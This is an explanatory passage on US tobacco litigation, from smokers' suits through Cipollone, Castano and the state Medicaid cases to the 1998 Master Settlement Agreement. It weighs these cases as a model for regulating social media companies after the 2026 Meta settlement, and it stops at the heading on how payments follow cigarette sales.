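# Tobacco litigation as a precedent for technology regulation: from civil settlements to statutes, and what that route lacks for online platforms

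## How a lawsuit can end in a rule

Smokers, their families, state governments and the federal government have sued cigarette makers in the United States since 1954. Lawyers, officials and journalists now cite this litigation as a model for dealing with social media companies. They usually describe a progression from lawsuits to a settlement, then to limits on marketing, and finally to a federal statute.

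Smokers began suing in about 1954, but their suits had no deep effect on tobacco control until about 1994, according to *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) appendix to the Surgeon General's fifty-year review of smoking and health. In 1994 states began suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, chiefly through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco* explains. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the largest cigarette makers in the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA). Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement* puts the payments at more than $200 billion over the first 25 years and lists a ban on billboards and cartoon advertising among the marketing limits. In 2009 Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug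 Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products.

The route from first suit to statute took 55 years. Moses's *The "Big" Blueprint*, an essay on tobacco law as a framework for technology, puts ten years between the initial lawsuit and the Act, which is right only if the count starts with the federal government's own suit in 1999. Events also did not follow the four stages neatly. A Senate bill that would have given the FDA broad powers over tobacco failed in 1998, before the states signed the MSA.

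Comparisons between tobacco and online platforms became common in October 2023, when 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to children. Sternlicht (2023), in *The $200 billion playbook that kneecapped Big Tobacco*, pointed out that two law firms involved in the 1998 tobacco settlement were also representing private plaintiffs against the platforms. Meta settled with 51 states and territories in August 2026, and Bomey and Moore (2026), in *Social media is having its Big Tobacco moment*, called the deal social media's version of the tobacco settlement. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejected that label, partly because the safeguards seemed too weak. The practical question is whether lawsuits, fines and settlements can produce lasting rules for digital products, or whether tobacco had something that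 platforms lack.

### What plaintiffs can ask for, and who can ask

A person who sues over an injury usually wants *damages*, money that compensates for the harm. The BMJ's *From tobacco to TikTok* (2026) reported that on March 25, 2026, a California jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $3 million in compensatory damages to the family of a child harmed by addictive platform design. The jury also recommended punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish. A *civil penalty* is a fine in a non-criminal case. It normally goes to the government, and its size depends more on what the company did than on what any one person lost. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states that took Meta to trial in August 2026 wanted changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties.

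A company that pays damages or a penalty doesn't have to change its conduct unless the judgment or settlement also includes *injunctive terms*, which require it to do certain things or stop doing them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes one such term, a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 that only a parent can lift.

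Most civil cases end before a verdict. In a *settlement*, the two sides close the case on terms they have negotiated, often without any admission of fault. Cigarette makers settled with a group of flight attendants in 1997, partway through a trial in Miami, and agreed to put $300 million into a foundation for research on smoking-related disease. In return, the plaintiff gives a *release*, a promise not to pursue certain claims. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the states released their own claims against Meta in 2026, but individuals and school districts kept theirs.

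An ordinary settlement is a contract, and the remedy for breaking it is usually another lawsuit. A *consent judgment*, or consent decree, is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a party that breaks it risks punishment for contempt of court. In 1983, for instance, after an organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters sued the city of Cleveland over discrimination, a federal judge there entered a decree in which the city agreed to promote more minority firefighters.

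Who sues also matters. In a *class action*, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar injury. The flight attendants sued this way for an estimated 60,000 nonsmokers who had breathed tobacco smoke at work. Their case was unusual because most class actions against cigarette makers failed, according to HHS. When many similar cases remain separate, a court may try one or a few first, in a *bellwether trial*, to show how the rest may go. Meta's trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 had this purpose. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first while dozens of other states waited.

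An *attorney general* is the chief legal officer of a state and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Many such suits rest on consumer-protection statutes, which forbid deceptive or unfair business practices. California accused Meta of breaking the state's False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law and a federal law on children's privacy. When a state claims that a company misled the public, it generally doesn't have to prove that the product made a particular person ill. *Public nuisance* is an older claim, developed by judges, against conduct that interferes with something the whole community has a right to. If a factory pollutes a town's river, the state can sue to make it stop and pay for the cleanup without counting every resident who fell sick.

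Much of this is state law, which federal law can displace through *preemption*. If Congress sets the wording of a warning label, a state cannot demand different wording, and a customer may lose the right to argue under state law that the company should have warned more clearly. A federal statute that follows a wave of lawsuits can therefore set a national rule and block some suits of the kind that led to it.

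### Where a settlement's rule differs from a statute's

A statute and a consent judgment might each require an app to hide the number of likes from minors, but they would differ in whom they bind, how long they last, who enforces them, who can change them, and whether a court has reviewed whether they are constitutional.

A statute binds everyone in the category it defines, including companies that do not yet exist, while a consent judgment binds only the parties that agreed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this limit in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), which arose from the firefighters' decree. The union representing most of the city's firefighters had objected to the promotion goals. The Court held that the union had a right to put its objections to the judge, but could not block the decree merely by withholding consent. The decree placed no legal duties on the union,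 which had not agreed to it. Similarly, competitors outside a settlement remain free to offer what the settling company has given up. Calvert notes that Google and TikTok were not parties to the states' case against Meta.

The parties to a settlement negotiate how long its terms last. The Cleveland decree was first planned to last nine years, with a possible six-year extension, but was cut to four years after objections and further negotiation. Meta's obligations expire after ten years. Parties can agree to permanent terms, but a defendant has good reason to press for an end date. After that date, the company may go back to its old practice unless some other law forbids it. A statute normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, though legislatures sometimes include an expiry date.

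The judge who enters a consent judgment keeps power over it but ordinarily waits for a party to complain. The Cleveland court, for example, retained jurisdiction to act on the application of any party. In a settlement with states, the attorneys general have to notice a violation and then spend time and money proving it. They can negotiate for help, such as an outside auditor with access to the company's records. A parent who thinks the company has broken its word usually cannot enforce the judgment, because the parent was not a party to it. A statute commonly assigns enforcement to an agency with its own staff and the power to write more detailed rules, as the FDA has for tobacco, and some statutes also let private people sue.

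Changing a consent judgment is easy if both sides want it and the judge approves. If only one side wants the change, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), that side must show a significant shift in facts or law and propose a modification that fits the shift. The Court framed this test for decrees that reform public institutions, so a private company cannot count on the same flexibility. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), the Court held that a court should make the necessary changes to a decree when a state shows good reason, and that otherwise the decree stands as written. A company that regrets its settlement is therefore in a worse position than one that dislikes a statute, because the second company can lobby for repeal.

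Congress, though, can undo a consent judgment by changing the law. In *System Federation v. Wright* (1961), a trial judge refused to alter a decree that forbade labor agreements Congress had since made lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an error because a consent decree is a judicial act and more than a contract between the parties. In the Cleveland case, the Court traced the duties in a decree to the parties' agreement. The two statements are compatible because the parties write the duties and the court gives them its authority.

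The constitutional point is the most contested for platforms. Technology companies have asked courts to block new statutes they object to. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, cites a California law that restricted minors' view of like counts. A federal appeals court provisionally blocked the provision in 2025, finding that California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. In 2026 Meta agreed in its settlement to hide like counts from teenagers by default. Kosseff argues that the states obtained something they could not have imposed directly, and compares the deal to "jawboning", in which officials press private companies to restrict speech that the government itself may not restrict.

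The Cleveland decision offers a partial answer, since the Court held that a consent decree may give broader relief than a judge could have ordered after a trial. The answer is partial because the limit at issue was a clause in the Civil Rights Act about court orders, and the Court left the union's possible constitutional claims for the trial judge. A settlement can thus bring a rule into force years before any statute would survive its legal challenges, but it leaves the legal question open. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation*, Meta's deal leaves unresolved both the First Amendment defense and the defense under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The next company to be sued can therefore raise both defenses.

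### From a suit to a statute

A lawsuit followed by a statute is weak evidence that the lawsuit caused the statute, especially when the two are years apart. For tobacco, fifteen years passed between the first state suits and the Act. A causal claim needs a mechanism. Three are plausible, and each would leave different evidence in the record.

Lawsuits can uncover facts through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Lawmakers can then quote a company's own memos in hearings and in the findings of a bill. The MSA required cigarette makers to publish documents of this kind. Lawmakers can use this material only if it becomes public, which courts and companies often prevent. Moses found several blacked-out pages in a complaint against Meta, beginning under a heading that alleged the company targets young users. An early settlement also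 limits what comes out. The Oakland trial was due to last through October 2026 but ended in its second week, before the remaining witnesses had testified. A pending bill can also influence a lawsuit. James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed Meta's decision to settle both to the evidence emerging at trial and to a bill then pending in California.

A suit can also make the defendant want uniform rules. A company under injunctive terms bears costs that its competitors don't, and a company facing fifty attorneys general may prefer one federal standard to fifty sets of demands. Either motive can lead a company that opposed legislation to support it. On the day of its settlement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, warning in an open letter that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. But more settlements could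 meet that request without any legislation from Congress. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said that if other platforms refused similar protections, the state would be "happy to take them to court," as Bomey and Moore reported. A company that does ask for a statute may also want it to preempt state laws and be weaker than the strictest of them.

Finally, a settlement can call for legislation. In the weaker form, the defendants only promise to support a law. In the flight attendants' settlement, the cigarette makers agreed to back a ban on smoking on all flights to or from the United States. Congress later passed one, though the promise does not show that the companies' support got it passed. In the stronger form, the settlement's main terms need an act of Congress to take effect. The attorneys general and the cigarette companies reached such a settlement in June 1997, and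 Senator John McCain's bill of April 1998 grew out of it. But no settlement can oblige a legislature to vote. When the bill failed, the attorneys general went back to the companies and negotiated the MSA, which could take effect without Congress.

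## Smokers' own lawsuits and the federal warning-label laws, 1954 to 1996

By June 1988 smokers and their families had sued cigarette makers about 300 times since the 1950s, and the companies had never lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*. By contrast, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* reported a Rand Corporation estimate that plaintiffs won nearly half of all product liability suits that went to trial. Congress passed its first two cigarette laws before any smoker had won in court, so no courtroom victory prompted them, and the second law made it harder for smokers to win.

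### Why smokers lost

A smoker who sued had to prove that cigarettes had caused their own illness. Population studies could show that smokers developed lung cancer more often than nonsmokers, but the companies could answer that the plaintiff might have fallen ill anyway. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman, died of lung cancer in 1984. When her family's case came to trial in 1988, the companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, and that statistics did not link her type of cancer to smoking.

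Proving causation was not enough either. According to OpenJurist's *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers Tobacco Company*, the jury in a 1960s case found that Chesterfield cigarettes were "the cause, or one of the causes" of a smoker's cancer. It also found that the manufacturer had not been negligent and had made no promise about its cigarettes that the smoker relied on.

The companies' other main defense was personal choice. They argued that once packs carried a warning, smokers were fully responsible for the result, and for decades courts agreed, according to EBSCO's *First Monetary Damages Are Awarded to the Estate of a Cigarette Smoker*. Defense lawyers described Cipollone as a strong-willed, well-informed woman who had ignored antismoking articles and her husband's pleas to quit. Her lawyers replied that she was addicted, since she had kept smoking after surgeons removed part of a cancerous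 lung. The companies were telling jurors that smokers had always known the danger while also denying that science had established it.

Tobacco companies also made suits ruinously expensive. *Up in Smoke* (Wietlispach, 2025) quotes an industry insider who said R.J. Reynolds had won its cases "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. The two law firms that brought the Cipollone case put more than $2 million of expenses and billable time into it over five years, and the jury awarded $400,000. The defendants then asked the court to make the plaintiff pay toward about $235,000 of their costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

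### What Congress required in 1965 and 1969

In 1962 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health, convened a committee to examine the evidence on smoking, which already included more than 7,000 publications. The committee's 1964 report concluded that cigarettes were a serious enough hazard to justify "appropriate remedial action," but it placed no duty on tobacco companies.

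The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, relied partly on the report in drafting a new rule. It would have required every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Several states also began to regulate labels and advertising. Congress asked the FTC to delay the rule, then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in July 1965.

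From January 1, 1966, the act required each pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health," which no longer mentioned death or cancer. The act also prohibited states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements. One of its declared purposes was to protect the national economy from a confusing variety of label rules. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that later interpreted both acts, Stevens (1992) identified the FTC rule and the states' proposals as the catalyst for the 1965 law.

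The advertising provisions were due to expire in July 1969. As the date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed to ban cigarette commercials. Congress intervened again with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which banned cigarette advertising on radio and television and required a new label stating that the Surgeon General "has determined that cigarette smoking is dangerous to your health." The act let the FTC act on print advertisements after July 1971, and the agency extended the warning to them in 1972.

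The 1969 act also rewrote the preemption clause. The old clause had barred any requirement that cigarette advertising include a "statement" about smoking and health. The new one barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes. The courts took more than twenty years to settle how far this change limited smokers' lawsuits.

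### *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942. She smoked Chesterfields until 1955 and then L&M filter cigarettes, both made by Liggett. In its 1952 magazine advertisements for Chesterfields, Liggett told readers to "play safe" and said a medical specialist had found no harm to the noses and throats of people who smoked the brand for six months. In August 1983 she and her husband Antonio sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard under New Jersey law.

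The companies argued that the federal label laws protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965. The trial judge disagreed, but in 1986 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, reversed him. It reasoned that Congress had struck a balance between informing smokers and protecting commerce, and that a jury would upset that balance by awarding damages against a company for giving only the warning Congress required. Time's *Butting Out a Lawsuit* reported that the decision might affect almost 100 pending suits.

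The trial therefore depended on what the companies had done before 1966. During the four-month trial, the family's lawyers introduced internal documents that the industry had never before had to hand over. In a 1972 memo, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, praised a twenty-year strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it."

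On June 13, 1988, the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. It found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and had breached an *express warranty*, the promise of safety in its advertisements. But it assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone for knowingly taking the risk, and awarded her estate nothing. It awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken warranty. This was the first money award a plaintiff had won against a tobacco company, according to Darnell and Nadler's *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial*.

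The Third Circuit set the award aside in 1990 and ordered a new trial. Becker (1990), in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, held that Liggett should have had the chance to prove that Rose Cipollone did not believe its advertisements. Becker, who described the label law's effect as "immunity from suit," also found that it had skewed the trial against the family. Jurors had weighed Cipollone's smoking after 1965 against her, but could not consider the companies' conduct in the same years.

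The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to decide how far that immunity went. In June 1992 it held that the 1965 act had not barred any suits for damages, because it only stopped legislatures and agencies from prescribing the wording of warnings. The 1969 act went further by covering any state "requirement," and Stevens reasoned that a damages award enforces a legal duty just as a regulation does. He then considered, for each claim, whether the duty behind it concerned smoking and health, came from state law, and applied to advertising or promotion.

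| What the smoker alleges | Under the 1969 act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings | Barred | State law would be adding a requirement to advertising |
| Advertising played down the federal warning | Barred | Prohibiting reassurance is the reverse of requiring a warning |
| The company tested or researched its product badly | Survives | The duty does not concern advertising |
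| The company broke a promise it made in an advertisement | Survives | The company created the duty itself |
| The company lied about important facts | Survives | The duty not to deceive is general and does not depend on smoking |
| The company hid facts that it had to disclose by some route other than advertising | Survives | The duty does not concern advertising |
| Companies conspired to deceive the public | Survives | The duty not to conspire to commit fraud is general too |

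Only four of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion about the 1969 act, but every result in the table had a majority. Three other justices thought the act barred none of these claims, so they joined the four in allowing some to survive. The remaining two would have barred more claims, so they joined the four in barring the others.

The Cipollone family could have retried the surviving claims. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, they instead dropped the case in November 1992, after nine years. They never collected any of the $400,000.

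Congress had required a one-sentence warning on cigarette packs. Cigarette companies cited it to juries as evidence that smokers knew the risk, and to judges as a reason to throw out claims that the companies should have said more. A weak statute can therefore leave an industry safer from lawsuits than no statute would, at least where it has a broad preemption clause. Congress can write a narrower clause, as it did in its 1986 law on smokeless tobacco, which stopped states from requiring their own warnings but expressly preserved suits for damages. Drafters of preemption clauses in bills on online platforms face the same choice. Smokers could still sue cigarette companies over lies and concealment, but to win on that ground they had to show what the companies had known.

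### The *Castano* class action

To get around the cost of individual suits, a group of lawyers filed *Castano v. American Tobacco*, in which they claimed to represent all nicotine-dependent people in the United States who had bought and smoked the defendants' cigarettes since 1943, along with their families. They sought compensation only for the addiction, not for cancer or other diseases. They argued that the companies had concealed that nicotine is addictive and had manipulated its level to keep people smoking. They hoped that a jury that agreed might also reject the defense that smoking was a personal choice. In 1995 a federal judge in Louisiana allowed the main questions about the companies' conduct to go forward as a class action.

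In March 1996, Liggett became the first tobacco company to settle a health-related suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit*. It admitted no guilt but agreed to give part of its profits over 25 years to programs that help smokers quit, and to follow some rules the FDA had proposed to protect children, including a ban on cartoon characters in advertisements. The settlement bound only Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, so its competitors could still use cartoons in their advertisements.

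Two months later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, ended the class action. Smith (1996), in *Castano v. The American Tobacco Company*, found that the trial judge had not considered how much state laws on fraud, warranty and product liability differ, or how a trial would work when smokers had started for different reasons and known different things. The judge had relied on an asbestos case with 893 claims under one state's law, whereas *Castano* involved millions of people, eight defendants and fifty years of conduct. No American court had yet tried a claim that treated addiction itself as the injury. Smith thought several juries should hear such claims one at a time before one jury decided the fate of the industry, partly because the risk of a single enormous verdict pushes defendants to settle even weak claims.

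The *Castano* lawyers had argued that individual suits were hopeless because the industry could always outspend a smoker. Smith answered that the well-financed lawyers behind the class could learn to beat the companies in individual trials. The lawyers first tried again with smaller classes. Kearns's *Decertification of Statewide Tobacco Class Actions* (1999) describes a series of suits limited to single states and argues that they faced the same obstacles as *Castano*.

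### The leaked papers and Grady Carter

In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired a paralegal, Merrell Williams, to sort the internal papers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, according to a PBS timeline. Williams took copies, which became public in the mid-1990s. They described research by Brown & Williamson and its affiliates from the 1950s to the 1970s, and allegedly showed that the companies had learned by 1963 that nicotine was addictive. More papers became public in the 1990s through government investigations and other lawsuits, and the states' settlements later led to the release of many more.

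Grady Carter, of Florida, was the first plaintiff to use the stolen papers at trial. He smoked Lucky Strikes from 1947 to 1972 and learned in February 1991 that he had lung cancer. He sued the brand's maker, American Tobacco, in February 1995, and Brown & Williamson became the defendant when the two companies merged. His lawyers avoided the preemption problem by claiming only that American Tobacco should have warned him before July 1969. PBS reports that his lawyer introduced 21 of the papers at the 1996 trial. The jury found the company negligent and its cigarettes unreasonably dangerous, and awarded $750,000.

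Brown & Williamson had grounds to appeal because the documents came from a company whose conduct was not on trial. In *Carter v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Florida Supreme Court held that they were admissible because a manufacturer must have expert knowledge of its product. Former American Tobacco executives had testified that their company never tested whether smoking was harmful or nicotine addictive, and the documents indicated what such tests would have found.

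This evidence weakened the defense that smokers had knowingly chosen the risk. A company can plausibly blame a smoker for taking a known risk if both knew the same things. If the industry had known for decades that its customers would struggle to stop, the smoker's choice looks less free and the company's silence looks worse. Documents alone didn't guarantee a verdict, since the Cipollone jury saw embarrassing memos and still rejected the fraud claims. Those memos mostly showed an industry trying to manage public doubt, whereas Carter's jury saw research on the product itself. No single trial can prove that this difference in evidence changed the outcome, but juries in California and Oregon returned verdicts of $51.5 million and about $80 million in early 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida Court Upholds Smoker's Award*.

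Carter waited nearly five years for his money. A Florida appeals court threw out the award, ruling that he had sued a few days too late, and the state's supreme court restored it in November 2000. *Ex-smoker gets $750k in lawsuit* (Word, 2001) reported that Brown & Williamson paid him $1,087,191, including interest, in March 2001. This was the first verdict in a smoker's suit that a tobacco company had paid, according to HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*. The judgment didn't require the company to change how it sold cigarettes, whereas the 46 states' settlement had set limits on marketing more than two years earlier.

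## The state lawsuits and the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998

By the time Grady Carter, an individual smoker, collected the money from his verdict, all fifty states had settled with the cigarette makers, using claims that did not depend on what any one smoker had known or chosen. Smoking cost the American health care system more than $50 billion in 1993, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). States paid part of that cost through Medicaid, but none had sued the companies to recover it before 1994.

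### Mississippi's claim for its own losses

Leckrone (2021), in *Mississippi Settles Lawsuit with Cigarette Makers*, traces the idea of a state lawsuit to Michael Lewis, a personal injury lawyer who suggested in May 1993 that Mississippi sue on behalf of its taxpayers. The state's attorney general, Mike Moore, filed the suit against thirteen tobacco companies on May 23, 1994.

Someone who pays another person's medical bill usually recovers the money through *subrogation*, which means taking over the injured person's claim. If a skier breaks a leg because of a faulty binding, the insurer that paid the hospital can sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer can raise every defense it would have had against the skier, including recklessness. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, used a skiing accident to argue that a state paying through Medicaid should face the same limits. A state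 suing this way would have had to prove its case one smoker at a time, against the defenses the companies already used against smokers (WHO, 2023).

Moore's lawyers argued instead that the companies had injured the state itself. Their main theory was *unjust enrichment*, under which someone who profits unfairly at another's expense must give up the gain. The companies had earned money on every pack, while Mississippi had paid when poor smokers fell ill. A jury might blame a smoker for ignoring a warning, but the state had not chosen to smoke, and Medicaid law required it to pay for eligible patients whatever had made them sick. The suit also alleged public nuisance and sought punitive damages, according to SourceWatch's *Mike Moore*.

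Moore chose the court with the same problem in mind. He filed in the Chancery Court of Jackson County, where a judge would decide the case without a jury, according to Justia's *Healthy Mississippi v. State of Mississippi*. The companies objected that this was the wrong court, and Governor Kirk Fordice objected that the attorney general had no authority to sue over Medicaid, a program the governor ran. The state's supreme court rejected both objections in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms*.

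Private lawyers paid for the case in exchange for a share of any recovery. The industry could no longer rely on outspending its opponents, and other states copied the arrangement. Critics complained that attorneys general hired politically connected lawyers, and that lawyers paid this way cared more about winning a large sum than about preventing deaths.

No state's claim reached a verdict, so the theory's legal strength remains uncertain. Union health funds similarly argued that cigarette makers should repay what the funds had spent on sick members. In 1999 the federal appeals courts for New York and Pennsylvania rejected that argument because the funds' losses were too indirect. Companies could also point out that states had collected cigarette taxes for decades. Still, a company facing dozens of state suits had to consider what a single loss would cost.

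### The four early settlements

Liggett was again the first company to give way. It settled with Mississippi and four other states, then with 22 states in March 1997. In the second deal, it agreed to declare that smoking causes lung cancer and that it had marketed to young people. *Mississippi’s Tobacco Suit Delayed 5 Weeks* in the Los Angeles Times reported that Liggett also promised to provide internal documents and witnesses to the states suing its competitors.

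The larger companies then settled with four states, one at a time, while a national deal waited on Congress.

| State | Date of settlement | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | July 3, 1997 | About $3.6 billion |
| Florida | August 25, 1997 | $11.3 billion |
| Texas | January 16, 1998 | $15.3 billion |
| Minnesota | May 8, 1998 | $6.6 billion, including a share for a private insurer |

Mississippi settled four days before its trial was due to start. The money was to come over 25 years, with further annual payments afterward. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, put the total at $3.67 billion. The deal placed no limits on marketing. In *Settlement in the Case of Moore v. The American Tobacco Company*, Novelli (1997) welcomed the settlement on behalf of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, but argued that going further would require a national policy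 set by federal law.

In 1994, before Florida sued, its legislature let the state sue manufacturers directly for Medicaid costs, use statistics to prove causation, and disregard defenses based on the smoker's conduct. Florida's supreme court upheld most of the act in 1996. The act strengthened the state's position in the later settlement. The settlement also required the companies to take down their billboards in Florida.

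Of the state lawsuits, Minnesota's came closest to a verdict. The state and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, a private health insurer, jointly sued the tobacco companies for $1.77 billion, accusing them of deceiving the public about smoking. The trial ran for more than three months in 1998, and the companies settled before the jury reached a decision.

The lasting product of the Minnesota case was evidence. The state's lawyers obtained about 33 million pages of internal company papers, far more than any earlier plaintiff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. The companies claimed that many of these papers were confidential communications with lawyers, so Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick had a special master, an outside reviewer who assists the court, examine a sample. The master's 140-page report described how the companies' public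 positions contradicted what they knew about disease and nicotine, and how lawyers controlled scientific research. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use* reported that one company paper dealt with research on smoking among children as young as five.

Fitzpatrick ordered the disputed papers released on March 7, 1998, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the rulings. Three weeks later he opened the whole collection to the public. The companies had asked him to do so, and the state's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had called their request a public relations ploy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998). The settlement required depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, to stay open for ten years, according to the University of California, San Francisco, which hosts an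 archive of industry documents.

The companies also agreed to end billboard advertising in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). They ended up paying more in other states too. Mississippi's deal entitled it to extra money if another state won better terms, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Foes Win a Vast Memo Arsenal* predicted that Minnesota's settlement would raise payments to several states. The same article reported that a Florida lawyer was already using a document from the Minnesota collection against Brown & Williamson in a smoker's case.

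### Who signed the national agreement

On November 23, 1998, five months after the McCain bill failed in the Senate, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, along with the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and four island territories. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed as "original participating manufacturers." The Idaho Attorney General (1998) has published the text.

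The Master Settlement Agreement excludes Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, which had already settled. Leckrone mistakenly counts Mississippi among the 46 states in the agreement and gives its value as $246 billion, which is the combined total for the agreement and the four earlier settlements.

Other companies could join the agreement later. An original signatory can sell a cigarette brand for use in the United States only to a buyer that takes on the same obligations for that brand. This rule keeps signatories from ending a brand's obligations by selling it to a company that never signed.

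### What the companies gave up

The marketing limits apply to all companies in the agreement, and most have no end date.

| Subject | Limit | Exception or end date |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | No advertising, promotion or marketing that targets people under 18 | States cannot use this clause against slogans or content that were lawful before the agreement |
| Cartoons | None in advertising or packaging, with Joe Camel named as an example | Drawings already on packs or in corporate logos on July 1, 1998 |
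| Billboards and transit | Remove within 150 days, including signs in stadiums, malls and video arcades | Signs of up to 14 square feet outside shops |
| Sponsorship | No brand names at concerts, team sports or events with many young spectators or any young contestants | One brand-name sponsorship a year, which may cover a whole racing series |
| Stadiums | No naming rights for cigarette brands | None |
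| Films, television and games | No payment for showing cigarettes or brands | Productions shown only in adult-only places |
| Clothing and other merchandise | No brand names from July 1999 | Goods used inside adult-only places |
| Free samples | Only in adult-only places | Extra packs that come with a purchase |
| Gifts for proofs of purchase | None without proof that the customer is an adult | A photo ID is enough proof |
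| Names of cigarettes | No new cigarettes named after other products, teams or celebrities | Names in use before July 1998 |
| Pack size | At least 20 cigarettes | Ended on December 31, 2001 |

The agreement also restricts the companies' conduct outside advertising. They may not make material misrepresentations about the health effects of tobacco or agree among themselves to suppress research. They may not oppose certain state laws, such as limits on vending machines or on tobacco advertising in schools, though they may still oppose cigarette taxes. Nor may they support any law, in Congress or elsewhere, that would reduce a state's rights under the agreement.

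Several of these limits would have been hard to impose by statute. Cigarette companies have First Amendment rights to advertise, and the 1969 label act stops states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In the MSA, the companies acknowledged that some terms might raise constitutional objections and waived those objections with respect to their own performance. Massachusetts also tried regulation, issuing rules against tobacco billboards near schools and playgrounds. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1969 act preempted those rules for cigarettes, even though a state could secure the removal of billboards by contract.

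The MSA also closed the Tobacco Institute, whose vice president had written the 1972 memo about creating doubt. It closed two organizations that had funded research as well, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The companies promised never to recreate the Council in any form. They could set up new trade associations, but these had to keep minutes and use lawyers who did not also work for member companies. For seven years, state antitrust officials who suspected a violation could inspect an association's records.

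Each company that originally signed the MSA had to publish on a website, with a searchable index, the papers it had handed over in the states' suits and several earlier cases. Until June 30, 2010, it had to add papers from any new lawsuit about smoking and health, usually within 45 days. Papers that a company still claimed as trade secrets or legal advice stayed private. *Open Doorway to Truth*, a later history of the Minnesota case, puts the combined release under the Minnesota settlement and the MSA at about 70 million pages. Later plaintiffs, researchers and lawmakers who had no part in the states' suits used the archive.

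The agreement gave a new foundation $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion between 1999 and 2003 for public education about smoking. The foundation became the American Legacy Foundation and is now called Truth Initiative. The agreement barred it from lobbying and from using the education money for a "personal attack on, or vilification of," any person or company. Lorillard later claimed that the foundation's advertisements broke the rule against attacks and vilification, but Delaware's supreme court ruled for the foundation in 2006. From 2004 the education fund was to receive another $300 million a year, but only while companies in the agreement held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market.

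### What the states gave up, and how they enforce the deal

In return, each state released every civil claim over the companies' past conduct relating to tobacco. For future conduct, it released only claims for money, including claims for health care costs such as Medicaid spending. An attorney general can still sue for a court order against a new deception.

The release extends to cities, counties and public hospitals as far as the state had power to bind them. If one of them sues on a released claim and wins, a company that originally signed the agreement can subtract what it pays from that state's share of the settlement. Individual smokers kept the right to sue for their own injuries. The release does not cover criminal liability or claims by Indian tribes, and the federal government, which had not signed, kept its claims.

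A court in each state entered the main terms as a consent judgment that only that state can enforce. To enforce the wider agreement, an attorney general normally gives 30 days' notice and then asks the court for an order. If a company breaks that order, the state can seek fines or contempt sanctions. Penalties apply only to the companies, not to their executives. For seven years after a state's settlement became final, its officials could inspect company records and question employees if they had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The companies also paid $50 million into a fund that helps states investigate and sue.

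### How the payments follow cigarette sales

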